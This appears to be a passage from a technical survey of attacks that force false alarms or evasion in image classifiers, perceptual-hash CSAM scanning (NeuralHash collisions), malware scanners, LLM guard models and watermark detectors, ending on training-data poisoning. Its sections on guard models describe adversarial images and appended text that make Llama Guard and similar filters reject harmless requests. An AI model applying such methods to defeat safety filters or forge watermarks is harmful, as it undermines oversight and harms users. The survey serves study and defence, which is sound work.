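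$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\, L_{\text{hinge}}$$

$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x+G(x))\big), \qquad L_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0,\; \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big)$$

The adversarial loss L_adv falls as the classifier's output moves towards the chosen wrong label. Xiao and colleagues use the logit difference from Carlini and Wagner's attack as this loss. In the realism loss L_GAN, D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is a real image. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this loss and the generator to lower it by making altered images that the discriminator rates as real. The size loss L_hinge is zero when the change has an L2 length of at most c, and otherwise equals the excess over c. If c is 1.5, a change of length 1.2 gives a loss of zero and one of length 1.7 gives a loss of 0.2.

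With changes limited to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, the full loss gave a success rate of 98.3%. Without the realism loss the rate was 91.1%, and with a plain L2 penalty, similar to Baluja and Fischer's, it was 86.2%. Xiao and colleagues also showed pairs of original and altered ImageNet-sized pictures to 50 people, who chose the altered picture as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. This is little evidence of the discriminator's effect, though, because the changes were at most 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps, which would be hard to see whatever method produced them.

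### Speed, strength and dependence on the target

Once trained, AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, while FGSM took 0.06 seconds and an optimisation attack took more than three hours. These times exclude training the generator. The time saved over FGSM hardly matters in practice, but a trained generator also no longer needs the classifier, so someone with brief access to a model can train a generator and keep using it after losing that access.

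The evidence on AdvGAN's strength is mixed. Against a robust MNIST network published by Mądry's group, AdvGAN reduced accuracy to 88.9%, compared with 93.7% for PGD, 91.7% for an optimisation attack and 95.2% for FGSM. One would not normally expect a fixed generator to beat a search tailored to each image, and the gap may reflect how many steps PGD ran, since more steps make it stronger. In another test, Xiao and colleagues trained generators against undefended MNIST networks and tried the resulting images on defended versions. The images succeeded 6% to 19% of the time, usually more often than those from other attacks but far less often than without a defence.

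When the target's internals are hidden, the generator needs a surrogate to train against. Xiao and colleagues first trained a surrogate on the target's outputs for ordinary images. The generator fooled the surrogate, but only 10% and 13% of its images fooled the two CIFAR-10 targets. They then alternated between training the generator and updating the surrogate with the target's outputs for the generator's latest images. This raised the success rates to 79% and 82%, because the surrogate could now learn how the target behaved on altered images as well. The updates require further queries, and the method uses the target's full output rather than just its top label.

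### Later generators

Xie, Wu and He (2024) point out in *NODE-AdvGAN* that AdvGAN's examples transfer poorly and that its changes are often larger than necessary. They replace AdvGAN's single pass with two to eight small steps, all computed by the same small network. The generator thus resembles an iterative attack, but it has learned the direction of each step instead of computing it from the classifier's gradient.

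Xie and colleagues also train the generator with one limit on the changes and use it with another. A smaller limit in training may force the generator to find patterns that matter to many networks. They choose the training limit by testing the generator on several classifiers, and report better transfer than with AdvGAN. A real attacker could tune the limit only on available models, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the best value for a hidden target is unknown.

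Other generators attack vision-language models. AnyAttack trains on a large collection of unlabelled images to produce changes that imitate any target image. AdvDiffVLM uses a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise in many small steps. It steers these steps with the gradients of several surrogates so that the result resembles the target image to them. The many steps make it slower in principle than a one-pass generator, and it still needs surrogates during the attack.

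Li, Zhao and colleagues compared AnyAttack and AdvDiffVLM with M-Attack at 16/255. AnyAttack succeeded on 42% of images with GPT-4o, 48% with Gemini 2.0 and 23% with Claude 3.5, but left visible, repetitive patterns. AdvDiffVLM reached only 2%, 1% and 0%, although its changes were more than twice as large as M-Attack's in L2 distance. This is possibly because it hides its changes in visually unimportant areas, while M-Attack and Zhang and colleagues' method work by changing the important ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues developed M-Attack themselves, but its lead is wide enough to show that searching over open encoders was clearly the stronger attack on these models in 2025.

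### Generators in the hands of a defender

A generator's speed is more useful to a defender, who may need millions of adversarial examples to train a robust classifier. Baluja and Fischer proposed training several generators against the current version of a classifier and replacing part of each training batch with the generators' outputs. The defender would keep only images that fool the classifier and stay close to the originals. When a generator stopped succeeding, a new one with another target class would replace it. Baluja and Fischer did not test this scheme, but their generators took hours to train, compared with weeks for the ImageNet classifier.

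Replacing the generators is essential because a classifier can learn to resist a fixed set of attacks and remain vulnerable to others. Papernot and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to defend a classifier on Google's service. They could not create new adversarial examples at every training step there, so they infrequently added large batches. The resulting classifier got 8.75% of ordinary digits wrong and, when they attacked it through a surrogate, 100% of the altered ones.

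Generators can also supply test cases for a detector, a secondary model that looks for signs of tampering. Baluja and Fischer's generators produced very different changes depending on their design, from checkerboard textures to a few orange dots on a dog's face, so a detector trained to spot the fine noise of gradient attacks might miss them. Any misses would reveal a weakness in the detector. If it catches every change, the defender can then add the detector's output to the generator's loss, as Baluja and Fischer suggest, and train the generator to fool both the classifier and the detector.

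## Forcing false matches in image-hash scanning

Some scanners look for copies of known images, such as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), rather than classifying each image. To cause a false positive, an attacker has to make a harmless image match an entry on the scanner's list of known images.

### From a picture to a short code

Possessing abuse images is a crime in many countries, so companies cannot keep a collection to check other images against. Organisations with legal permission, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the US, hold the images and give companies a list of hashes, which are short codes computed from the files. A cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so resaving a picture would prevent a match. Scanners therefore use perceptual hashes, which give similar-looking images similar codes.

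Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, write the matching rule for an image X and a list of images X₁ to X_N as

$$\text{flag } X \text{ if } d\big(h(X),\, h(X_i)\big) \le T \text{ for some } i$$

Here h is the hash and d is usually the Hamming distance, the number of bits in which two hashes differ. Raising the threshold T catches more altered copies but also flags more unrelated pictures. Microsoft's PhotoDNA accepts hashes that are close, while Apple's NeuralHash requires identical ones (T = 0).

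Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how NeuralHash works. It resizes the picture to 360 by 360 pixels, and a network with 1.8 million parameters turns it into a list z of 128 numbers. NeuralHash then computes 96 weighted sums of these numbers, each with its own fixed list of weights b_i, and keeps only their signs:

$$h_i = 1 \text{ if } b_i \cdot z > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

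Suppose there were only two numbers and three sums, with weights (1, −1), (−2, 3) and (−1, 3). A picture with z = (2, 1) gives sums of 1, −1 and 1, so its code is 101. A slightly altered copy with z = (1.9, 1.1) gets the same code, as intended. But any other picture whose three sums have the same signs also gets that code, including one with z = (20, 10).

Apple's security review of the system (2021) stresses that NeuralHash is not a classifier and was not trained on abuse images. It is still a neural network, so anyone with its parameters can calculate how each pixel affects each of the 96 sums.

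### Apple's plan and its safeguards

In August 2021 Apple announced that its devices would hash photos as they uploaded them to iCloud Photos. The device would attach an encrypted result to each photo without determining whether the photo had matched. Apple's servers could decrypt the matching results only after an account had reached a threshold, initially 30 matches. A different hash would then check low-resolution copies of the matching photos, and a human reviewer would look at those that matched again. Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC only after this review.

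The threshold was meant to keep accidental matches from flagging an account. Apple compared 100 million harmless photographs with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. It then assumed a much higher rate of one in a million, and chose the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, a library of a million photos would have one accidental match on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be below one in 10^32 if matches are independent.

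Open Privacy objected that nobody outside Apple knew what the test photographs showed and that the hash might perform differently on different kinds of pictures. Someone with hundreds of similar photos could then have many accidental matches at once. Matches are also not independent if an attacker produces them on purpose.

### The first collisions

It took about two weeks for someone to extract the network. A Reddit user called AsuharietYgvar found it among hidden functions in iOS 14.3, a version of the iPhone's software already in use, and rebuilt it as a program anyone could run, according to AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3*. Early tests relayed by Bruce Schneier in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) found that the hash tolerated resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation.

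The first collision, a pair of different images with the same hash, followed within hours, according to a news report quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021). Cory Cornelius made it. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) report in *Bugs in our Pockets* that within 48 hours of the code's publication, others had made more collisions and released a toolkit for producing them.

Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one and that its servers would check every match with a second, independent hash. Apple had already described this second hash in a security review that MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) dates to 13 August, several days before the first collision.

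Apple had postponed the launch by early September and later scrapped the plan, according to *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*. Critics objected to the collisions, and they also feared that governments would use the system for mass surveillance.

### How an attacker makes a collision

The final bits, like class labels, have no gradient to follow, so the attack uses the 96 sums instead. Each sum with the wrong sign for the target code adds a penalty that grows with its distance from zero. Small gradient steps reduce the total penalty until every sign is right, while a second penalty term discourages visible changes to the image.

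In the example with three sums, suppose the attacker wants the code 111 instead of 101. Only the second sum has the wrong sign. Changing the picture so that z moves from (2, 1) to (2, 1.5) raises that sum from −1 to 0.5 and leaves the other two positive.

Struppek and colleagues used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for the secret list and tried to make 10,000 ImageNet pictures match it. They succeeded with 90.81% of the pictures, after an average of 1,190 steps. Most of the altered pictures had patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice.

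The attack aimed each picture at the closest code on the list, which made the task easier. Two random 96-bit codes differ in 48 bits on average, but the closest of 20,580 random codes would typically differ in just under 30. An attacker who knows only one listed code cannot choose among targets, but can try many harmless pictures and keep whichever starts closest to that code.

Evading a match was much easier than forcing one. Since NeuralHash requires identical hashes, changing one bit is enough, and Struppek and colleagues did this for all 10,000 pictures in an average of about five steps. Mirroring a picture changed 29% of the bits in its hash.

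Both of these optimised attacks require the network's parameters. In *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NEURALHASH*, Bhatia and Meng (2022) studied what an attacker could do with only the ability to hash images. They blended pairs of unrelated images in varying proportions and found that NeuralHash's code moved gradually, and roughly linearly, from one image's code to the other's. An ideal hash would give most of the blends unrelated codes.

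This regularity let them search among blends instead of all possible pictures. Starting with 250 images, their program combined and adjusted blends for 50 rounds, keeping those whose codes were closest to a target. Across 150 targets, the resulting codes matched their targets about six standard deviations better than chance, which is about 77 of the 96 bits if the bits of unrelated codes behave like coin tosses.

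Bhatia and Meng found no exact collision, so none of these pictures would have triggered Apple's scanner. Their evasion attack, which mixed a small share of another picture into the original, worked on all 10,000 pairs they tried. It changed the original's hash while barely changing its appearance.

### Accidents and deliberate collisions

The rate of accidental collisions depends on which images are compared. The computer-vision company Roboflow (2021) hashed all 1.43 million ImageNet images and looked for identical hashes. Apart from exact duplicates, it found 595 collisions, mostly between resized, cropped or watermarked versions of the same picture, which are supposed to match. Two collisions were between unrelated pictures, one pairing a nail with a ski and the other a hatchet with a nematode worm.

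The 1.43 million images form just over a trillion pairs, half of Roboflow's figure, which counts each pair twice. The rate is therefore about one false match per 500 billion pairs. If all 2^96 codes were equally likely, the chance of a single collision in the whole collection would be about one in 10^17, so the hashes of real pictures are evidently concentrated in a small part of the available codes.

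A scanner compares every photo with every entry on its list, so its false positive rate per photo is much higher than the rate per pair. At one false match in 500 billion pairs, a list of 15,000 entries would produce three per 100 million photos, the rate Apple measured. A list of a million entries would produce about two per million photos, twice Apple's worst-case assumption. But the per-pair rate is based on only two collisions, too few for a precise estimate, and both involved pictures with plain backgrounds, which may collide more often than others.

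An attacker can deliberately make an image produce a particular code, which cryptographers call finding a second preimage. With an ideal 96-bit hash, trial and error would take about 4 × 10^28 attempts, compared with the 1,190 steps that Struppek and colleagues needed on average.

When an attacker can force false matches, the number of false alarms also depends on how widely they can spread an image. If a service scans a billion images and one in a million matches by accident, it gets 1,000 false matches. If an attacker gets a single colliding image into 100,000 accounts, the service gets another 100,000, even though the accidental match rate has not changed.

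Under Apple's plan, an account would have been flagged only after 30 matches, so those 100,000 matches, one per account, would not have flagged anyone. The attacker would have needed 30 different colliding images in each account, or three million matches, and the owners would have had to upload them to iCloud Photos. The threshold meant the attack took more work but could not rule it out, since an attacker who can make one colliding image can make 30.

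### Scanning on the user's own device

Abelson and colleagues, a group of 14 security researchers, oppose all client-side scanning, in which software on a person's own device searches for prohibited material. They argue in part that it helps attackers, who can copy the scanner from a phone and test pictures on it where no one can log their queries. They accept that false-positive attacks also work against servers, but claim that access to the device makes such attacks easier. Outsiders quickly made collisions for NeuralHash, which supports this claim.

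The attacker needs both access to the hash and a code that is on the list. Apple would have encrypted the list and hidden the result of each comparison from the phone. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* points out that this protection is incomplete, since anyone who has a listed image and knows the algorithm can compute the image's code.

Abelson and colleagues also describe an attack through the list itself. The attacker alters an abuse image, rather than a harmless picture, so that its code equals that of, say, a well-known protest photograph. The organisations that compile the list would have good reason to add the altered image, since it shows abuse. Unaltered copies of the protest photograph would then match the list.

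Apple planned to accept only codes supplied by organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions, to guard against any one government. Abelson and colleagues reply that governments can collude, and give Russia and Belarus as an example. The rule also wouldn't help if honest organisations in both jurisdictions had listed the same altered image. Only the later checks could then keep a match from being reported.

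The first of those checks, the second hash, works only if pictures that collide under NeuralHash rarely collide under it too. Producing different codes doesn't guarantee this, because a second hash that merely scrambled NeuralHash's codes would preserve every collision, as the blog Educated Guesswork explains. The blog guessed that Apple's second hash had a similar structure to NeuralHash but different features, and suggested that Apple publish figures on how much the two overlapped.

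Roboflow tried a rough version of such a check with CLIP, an open model that matches pictures with text. Given one of the first forged pairs, CLIP associated the real image with words related to dogs and the synthetic one with words such as "generated". This is encouraging, but the forger had not tried to fool CLIP. An attacker who expects a second check can design an image to fool several networks at once and hope that it also fools the hidden one.

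Keeping the second hash secret makes a false match harder to force, because the attacker cannot measure progress against it. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether that hash is independent of the first. Educated Guesswork notes that Apple could not count on keeping the hash on the phone secret, because its promise of verifiable software depended on people being able to reverse-engineer that software.

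Human review is the strongest protection against a false report. A reviewer who sees a nail or a protest march will not report it as child abuse, whatever its hash. Review offers much less protection against an attacker who wants to waste the reviewers' time. At five seconds per picture, three million forged matches would take about 4,200 hours to check. A second hash that stopped 99% of them would cut this to 42 hours, while one that shared NeuralHash's weaknesses might save very little time.

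Abelson and colleagues object instead that Apple could change these safeguards. A government could press the company to lower the threshold of 30 or to search for other kinds of picture. That is a real weakness if the worry is state surveillance, but it does not show that an outside forger could have got an innocent person reported under the rules Apple proposed.

### Hardening hashes since then

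Jain and colleagues attacked five common hashes other than NeuralHash without using their internal workings and evaded detection with more than 99.9% of images. They estimate that raising the threshold enough to make this difficult would probably flag more than a billion images a day on large messaging services. A higher threshold would also make false matches easier to forge. If a 96-bit hash accepted differences of up to 10 bits, each entry on the list would match about 13 trillion codes instead of one.

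*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DualShield, a system designed to make existing hashes harder to evade without retraining them. DualShield slightly alters a picture before its owner publishes it, so that later copies match more reliably. When someone uploads a possible copy, the system compares many versions of the two pictures with random noise added and takes the majority answer. Across eight hashes, the average success rate of evasion attacks with full knowledge of the system fell from 98.6% to 11.8%, and for NeuralHash from 100% to 20.6%.

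DualShield addresses only evasion. Sun and colleagues did not test deliberate collisions, but they measured how often unrelated pictures matched by accident and found rates near zero for most of the hashes. Evasion figures are not enough to judge a hash, because one in their comparison resisted every evasion attack with DualShield but matched 100% of the unrelated pairs with or without it. DualShield's first step also requires someone to alter each picture before publication, which suits a photographer protecting copyright better than a scanner looking for abuse images already in circulation.

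Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) consider both evasion and collisions in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of ways to establish where a picture came from. They discuss attackers who change a picture's hash to hide its origin, attribute it to the wrong source or overload the checking service. They recommend using signed records of a picture's history, linked to an invisible watermark, rather than repairing the hash, although attackers can target watermarks too. They think perceptual hashing cannot give high-confidence results by itself but remains useful to investigators who examine possible matches by hand.

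Because hashes can collide, Young and colleagues recommend manual review of possible matches, which may require storing a small copy of each original alongside its hash. Apple could not have stored copies of abuse images because it was not allowed to hold them. Its reviewers would have had to judge whether a flagged picture showed abuse without seeing the listed image it supposedly matched.

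## Forcing false alarms in malware scanners, content filters and watermark detectors

Attackers can also force false alarms in systems that have no list of known images. Malware scanners, content filters and watermark detectors typically flag whatever scores above a threshold, so an attacker can alter something harmless to raise its score past the threshold.

### Harmless programs that scanners flag

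Software that disguises malware usually alters a malicious file repeatedly until the scanner no longer flags it. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) used versions that start with a harmless program and alter it until the scanner flags it as malicious.

The other necessary changes were also small. Attacks that follow the gradient reverse its sign, so each step moves the file towards the malware class. Attacks that paste in pieces of other files take them from malware instead of harmless software. The pieces go where they never run, such as the end of the file, so the program should still work as before.

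Kozák and Jureček altered programs from a clean Windows 10 installation to make two research classifiers flag them as malware. The classifiers were MalConv, a neural network, and a set of decision trees that uses measurements taken from the file. They labeled between 16% and 98% of the altered programs as malware, depending on the method. The most successful method rewrote an old header that Windows programs keep only for compatibility with MS-DOS. Earlier research had found that MalConv relies on this header, although it has nothing to do with what a modern program does.

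When used for the more usual purpose of hiding malware, the same method fooled MalConv on only 56% of malware files. Of the eight combinations of method and classifier, three had higher success rates at causing false alarms and five at hiding malware, so neither task is clearly easier. These rates exclude files that an attack did not change, most of which the classifier had already misclassified.

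Commercial products may be harder to fool. One of the methods hid 97.7% of malware from MalConv in earlier tests, but only 48.3% from commercial scanners. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes a way to cause false alarms in antivirus software using only its verdicts. The attack collects short malware byte sequences that tend to trigger the scanner, then adds them to a harmless file one after another until the scanner flags it. The purpose is to corrupt the training data of other scanners.

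An altered copy of a program does not by itself make a scanner flag the original, so an attacker who wants to hurt the vendor directly has to get altered copies onto people's computers. If the vendor digitally signed the program, changing the file also invalidates the signature, which gives the scanner a simple way to tell the copy from the original.

### Harmless images that guard models reject

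A guard model is a separate model that checks a user's request before a chatbot or image editor handles it. It labels the request's picture and text "safe" or "unsafe" and gives a category of risk, such as violent crime. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) imagine an attacker who posts slightly altered pictures of pets and landscapes online. People download them and use them in ordinary requests, which the guard model then rejects.

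The attacker cannot know what text people will send with the picture. One existing method alters the picture until the guard model answers "unsafe" to a fixed set of sample requests. Against Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard model from Meta, this worked 96.5% of the time with the sample requests but only 68.7% of the time with new, realistic ones. Shi and colleagues therefore also move the picture's embedding towards those of many images that really are unsafe. The success rate was 38% with one of these reference images and 85% with 100.

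The attack was tested on four guard models: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. With realistic requests, the models rejected 76% to 86% of images altered by up to 16/255, and 70% to 81% of those altered by up to 8/255. They rejected at most 0.4% of the unaltered images, but images and requests that already caused rejections had been filtered out.

The attacker can also choose which violation the filter reports. By using reference images from only one category, Shi and colleagues made Llama Guard 3 Vision label harmless pictures as violent crimes 80.6% of the time and as sex-related crimes 79.8% of the time. The choice matters if a service suspends accounts for some categories but only refuses the request for others.

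Images made for one guard model fooled the others less than 4% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the models' different image encoders, and note that it would suit a company attacking a rival's filter, because its own would keep working. But they attacked only one model at a time. M-Attack fooled commercial models by optimising against several encoders at once, and a similar attack on guard models might transfer much better. Without such transfer, the attacker needs the target's weights, so these results apply to guard models that anyone can download, not to closed moderation services.

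Simple image processing helped only a little. At 8/255, compressing the pictures as JPEGs reduced the success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%. Blurring reduced it to 67.0%, and averaging neighbouring pixels to 61.4%.

### Refusals caused by added text

A similar attack works with text alone. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) assumes that the attacker can change the template that a user's software wraps around every request, for instance by exploiting a security flaw or tricking the user into installing a malicious template. The attacker adds a short piece of text that makes the safety system refuse whatever the user asks. To find this text, a search program starts from an openly harmful request and repeatedly replaces or deletes parts of it. The search prioritises short versions that no longer look harmful but still cause refusals.

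With access to the model's weights, the attack made the first three versions of Llama Guard refuse 96%, 97% and 99% of harmless requests. It did this by adding about 35 to 42 characters to the end of each request. When the search was limited to English words that were not on a list of toxic words, the rates were 81%, 98% and 98%. Placing the added text at a random position in the request reduced the rates to 54%, 80% and 84%. Long requests were harder to block than short ones. Across the tests, the newest version was more vulnerable than the first, which suggests that its developers had paid little attention to this kind of attack.

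The attack was much weaker on OpenAI's models, whose weights are secret. Using only the models' answers, Zhang and colleagues caused refusals for at most 53% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 16% to GPT-4o, compared with 87% for Llama Guard 3 under the same conditions. Text made for Llama Guard 3 worked 66% of the time on Llama Guard 2 but 0.7% on GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's reasoning protects it, but this is doubtful because GPT-4o has no separate reasoning stage before it answers. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

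### How a watermark detector decides

A watermark is a hidden signal that marks a text or picture as the output of an AI system. According to *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025), China requires watermarks on AI-generated content, and the European Union's AI Act has similar rules. The paper distinguishes robustness, meaning that the watermark survives changes such as cropping and compression, from security, meaning that nobody else can produce it. If anyone can copy a watermark, it is poor evidence of where a picture came from, even if it is robust.

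Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, describe a common watermark for text. Before the model chooses each word, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the system makes green words slightly more likely. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which may be parts of words.) The detector uses the same key to compute a score S for a text x, here the number of green words, and compares it with a threshold τ (tau):

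$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } S(x) \ge \tau$$

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. An ordinary text of 200 words then has about 100 green words by chance. If the words behave like independent coin tosses, flagging texts with 117 or more green words gives a false positive rate of about 1%. A watermarked text in which 70% of the words are green has about 140, well above the threshold.

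A forger who learns which words a watermark favors, called green words, can use more of them. One method tested by Li and colleagues learns the green words by querying the watermarked model, and the detector accepted 98% to 100% of its forged texts as watermarked. When the texts also had to reach a minimum quality score from an automatic judge, the success rate was 47% to 64%. The method needs the model's scores for individual words, which a service can withhold.

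*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that most current schemes use the same key to create and detect watermarks. Anyone who obtains the detector's key may therefore be able to forge the watermark, so distributing detectors widely is risky.

### Forging a watermark from one picture

Many image watermarks are faint patterns that software adds to a finished picture. The pattern encodes a string of bits, which the detector reads and compares with the expected message. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) copied such patterns from a single watermarked picture without access to the detector.

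They first trained a secondary model to give clean photographs higher scores than copies with artificial waves, lines or noise. It never saw a real watermark. The attack then takes a watermarked picture x_w and changes it in small gradient steps to raise its score, which gives an estimate x̂ of the clean original. The difference between the two is the estimated watermark, and the attacker adds it to another picture y:

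$$\hat{w} = x_w - \hat{x}, \qquad y' = y + \hat{w}$$

The secondary model is also vulnerable to adversarial examples. In an early version, the gradient steps raised the score by adding checkerboard patterns and left the watermark in place. Souček and colleagues solved this by also training the model on corrupted pictures that they had altered to raise its score. Without this step, the forged bits for one watermark, Video Seal, were no more accurate than random guesses.

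The table compares their method with two older ones that need many pictures carrying the same message. It shows the percentage of bits that the detector read correctly from the forged pictures, where guessing would give 50%.

| Watermark | One picture (Souček and colleagues) | Average of 100 pictures | Network trained on 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIN | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| MBRS | 83% | 91% | 50% |
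| TrustMark | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Video Seal | 83% | 59% | 74% |

Matching 83% of the bits may be enough for a forgery, depending on the length of the message and how the detector uses it. MBRS hides 256 bits, so an 83% match is about 212 bits, while guessing would match 128 on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A detector that only checks whether the watermark is present would accept the forgery, but a system that needs every bit to identify a user might still reject it.

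Souček and colleagues attribute the weakness to detectors that check for the pattern regardless of the picture it is in. Averaging many pictures works poorly on Video Seal because its pattern varies with the picture, but its detector largely ignores the picture and accepts a pattern made for a different picture. They recommend training detectors to reject watermarks transplanted in this way. TrustMark was the hardest to forge, possibly because both its pattern and its detector depend on the picture.

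### A watermark that reports forgeries

Other watermarks are added during generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise, and the watermark is a secret pattern in that noise. A forger with a similar model can run the process roughly backwards on a watermarked picture to recover the noise. The forger can then generate a new picture from it, or alter a real photograph until running it backwards gives the same noise. *PP-Mark* (2026) tested the transfer of two such watermarks to other pictures and reported success rates of 92% to 97% for Tree-Ring and 100% for Gaussian Shading.

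*Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) presents a scheme called Tripwire-WM that detects these forgeries and reports them to the model's owner. The image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 starts from noise made up of 16,384 positive and negative numbers. Tripwire-WM builds on watermarks that use only the signs of these numbers, and it stores a 128-bit summary of what the picture shows in the numbers' sizes.

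The system generates each picture twice because the summary has to be in the noise before the picture exists. It makes a draft, summarises it with a secret network, writes the summary into the noise and generates the final picture, using the same signs both times. If a forger takes the noise from a picture of a dog and uses it for a picture of a riot, the result still carries the summary of the dog picture. The detector compares the stored summary with the picture and reports a forgery if they do not match. The signs also contain a serial number that identifies the picture the forger copied. If heavy processing has made the summary unreadable, the detector normally rejects the picture as "unverified" without reporting a forgery.

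Wang and colleagues tested the detector against forgers who had the owner's image generator. With prompts from a standard set of photo captions, the detector accepted at most 1.8% of newly generated forgeries and reported about 94%. It reported all of the altered photographs, although with 100 photographs per test the true acceptance rate could be as high as about 3%. With a second set of prompts, less like those used to train the summary network, it accepted 11% to 13% of the generated forgeries. An earlier scheme, SemBind, accepted up to 61% of generated forgeries and 55% of altered photographs. It dismissed the rest as unwatermarked, so the owner would never have learned of the attempts.

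Tripwire-WM wrongly flagged at most 1.0% of genuine watermarked pictures as forgeries, even after blurring or compression. A rival detector that looks for unusual noise flagged more than 95% of genuine pictures after blurring. With such a detector, ordinary image processing causes many false alarms even without an attacker.

The scheme depends on keeping the summary network secret. A forger with a copy of it could get 83% of generated forgeries accepted by adding changes of at most 2/255. An extra check stopped this attack, but Wang and colleagues did not test it against a forger who knows about the check. They also assume that forgers cannot query the detector. The summary is also coarse, so it distinguishes a dog from a cat but not one dog from another.

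### Why moving the threshold does not solve the problem

An operator who gets too many false alarms can raise the detection threshold. In the text example, raising it from 117 green words to 134 cuts the false positive rate on ordinary texts from 1% to about one in a million. But it also cuts the detection rate for watermarked texts that have been edited until only 60% of their words are green, from about 69% to about 3%. A forger who uses 160 green words still triggers a false alarm at either threshold.

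Tripwire-WM has the same trade-off in how closely it requires a picture to match its summary. At a setting meant to accept 99.5% of genuine pictures, it accepted none of the altered photographs. When Wang and colleagues loosened the requirement to accept every genuine picture, up to 6% of the altered photographs also passed.

A poor defence can make a safety system miss more harmful requests and raise more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues tried two defences against their text attack, one that randomly changes the request and one that adds protective text. The attack succeeded less often, but the safety systems then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and flagged more than 10% of harmless ones.

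Some attackers may force false alarms to persuade a company to relax its content filter, or users to switch it off. Harmful material then gets through without anyone having to disguise it.

### Who is harmed, and what further checks can do

Someone whose harmless picture triggers a guard model can usually try another, so the harm is small unless it happens to many people or leads to a suspended account. When a malware scanner wrongly blocks a program, the program's vendor can lose sales and the scanner's maker can lose its users' trust. A forged watermark can do more lasting damage. It can make a real photograph of a crime look AI-generated, so that the people responsible can dismiss it as fake, or make a company's image generator appear to have produced something illegal. Even without an attacker, false positives may fall unevenly. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* raises the concern that people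 learning English could be accused more often of writing like an AI.

As with image hashes, a second check helps only if an attacker cannot easily fool both checks at once. The altered images of Shi and colleagues rarely fooled a second guard model, so a service could block a request only when two models with different encoders both flag it. This rule would miss more harmful images. If each model catches 90% of them and their errors are independent, both models flag only 81%. For software, a better second check is to run the program and watch what it does, because the alterations are meant to leave its behaviour unchanged, but this takes longer than scanning the file.

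There is little direct evidence on how well human review works against these attacks, but the effort it takes should vary widely. A person can see in seconds that a rejected picture shows a landscape, so the main risk is having too many pictures to review, as with forged hash matches. Checking a suspicious program takes an expert much longer. The text attack is easier to deal with, since one piece of text added to the template causes all the refusals and removing it ends the attack. Zhang and colleagues advise users who notice many failed requests to inspect the whole path from their software to the model.

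Reviewers are least useful for watermarks, which they cannot see. They may not be able to tell whether a convincing photograph is real by looking at it, and the detector's verdict is what they are trying to check. With Tripwire-WM's serial number, a reviewer can compare the original picture, if the owner has kept it, with the one that now carries its watermark.

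## Poisoning the training data

An attacker has to alter each file or picture to force a false alarm in a trained model. But an attacker who can influence the training data can change the model so that it misclassifies unaltered inputs in the way the attacker wants. Spam filters were an early target because they keep learning from the mail they receive.

A simple spam filter can set each word's weight to the logarithm of its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. Suppose a company's filter has learned from 1,000 messages of each kind, and "invoice" occurs in 2 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its weight is ln(0.002/0.05), or −3.2, which counts strongly towards "legitimate". A rival then sends the company 100 spam messages that mention invoices. Staff mark them as spam, the filter retrains, and "invoice" now occurs in 102 of 1,100 spam messages. Its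 weight rises to +0.6, so the word in a real invoice counts slightly towards "spam". The staff labelled every message correctly, and the rival controlled only what the spam contained.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked the SpamBayes filter by adding spam that contained an entire dictionary to its training data. Almost any legitimate message shares words with such spam, and controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. A narrower attack used words the attacker expected in one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, to block that message.

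### Wrong labels and hidden triggers

In general, a poisoner chooses a set of examples P to add to the clean data D, knowing that the victim will train on both:

$$\max_{P}\; A(\theta^*) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D\,\cup\, P} L(\theta, x, y)$$

θ* stands for the victim's trained parameters, and A measures how well they meet the attacker's goal. Solving this exactly would require retraining the model for every candidate P, so practical attacks use approximations.

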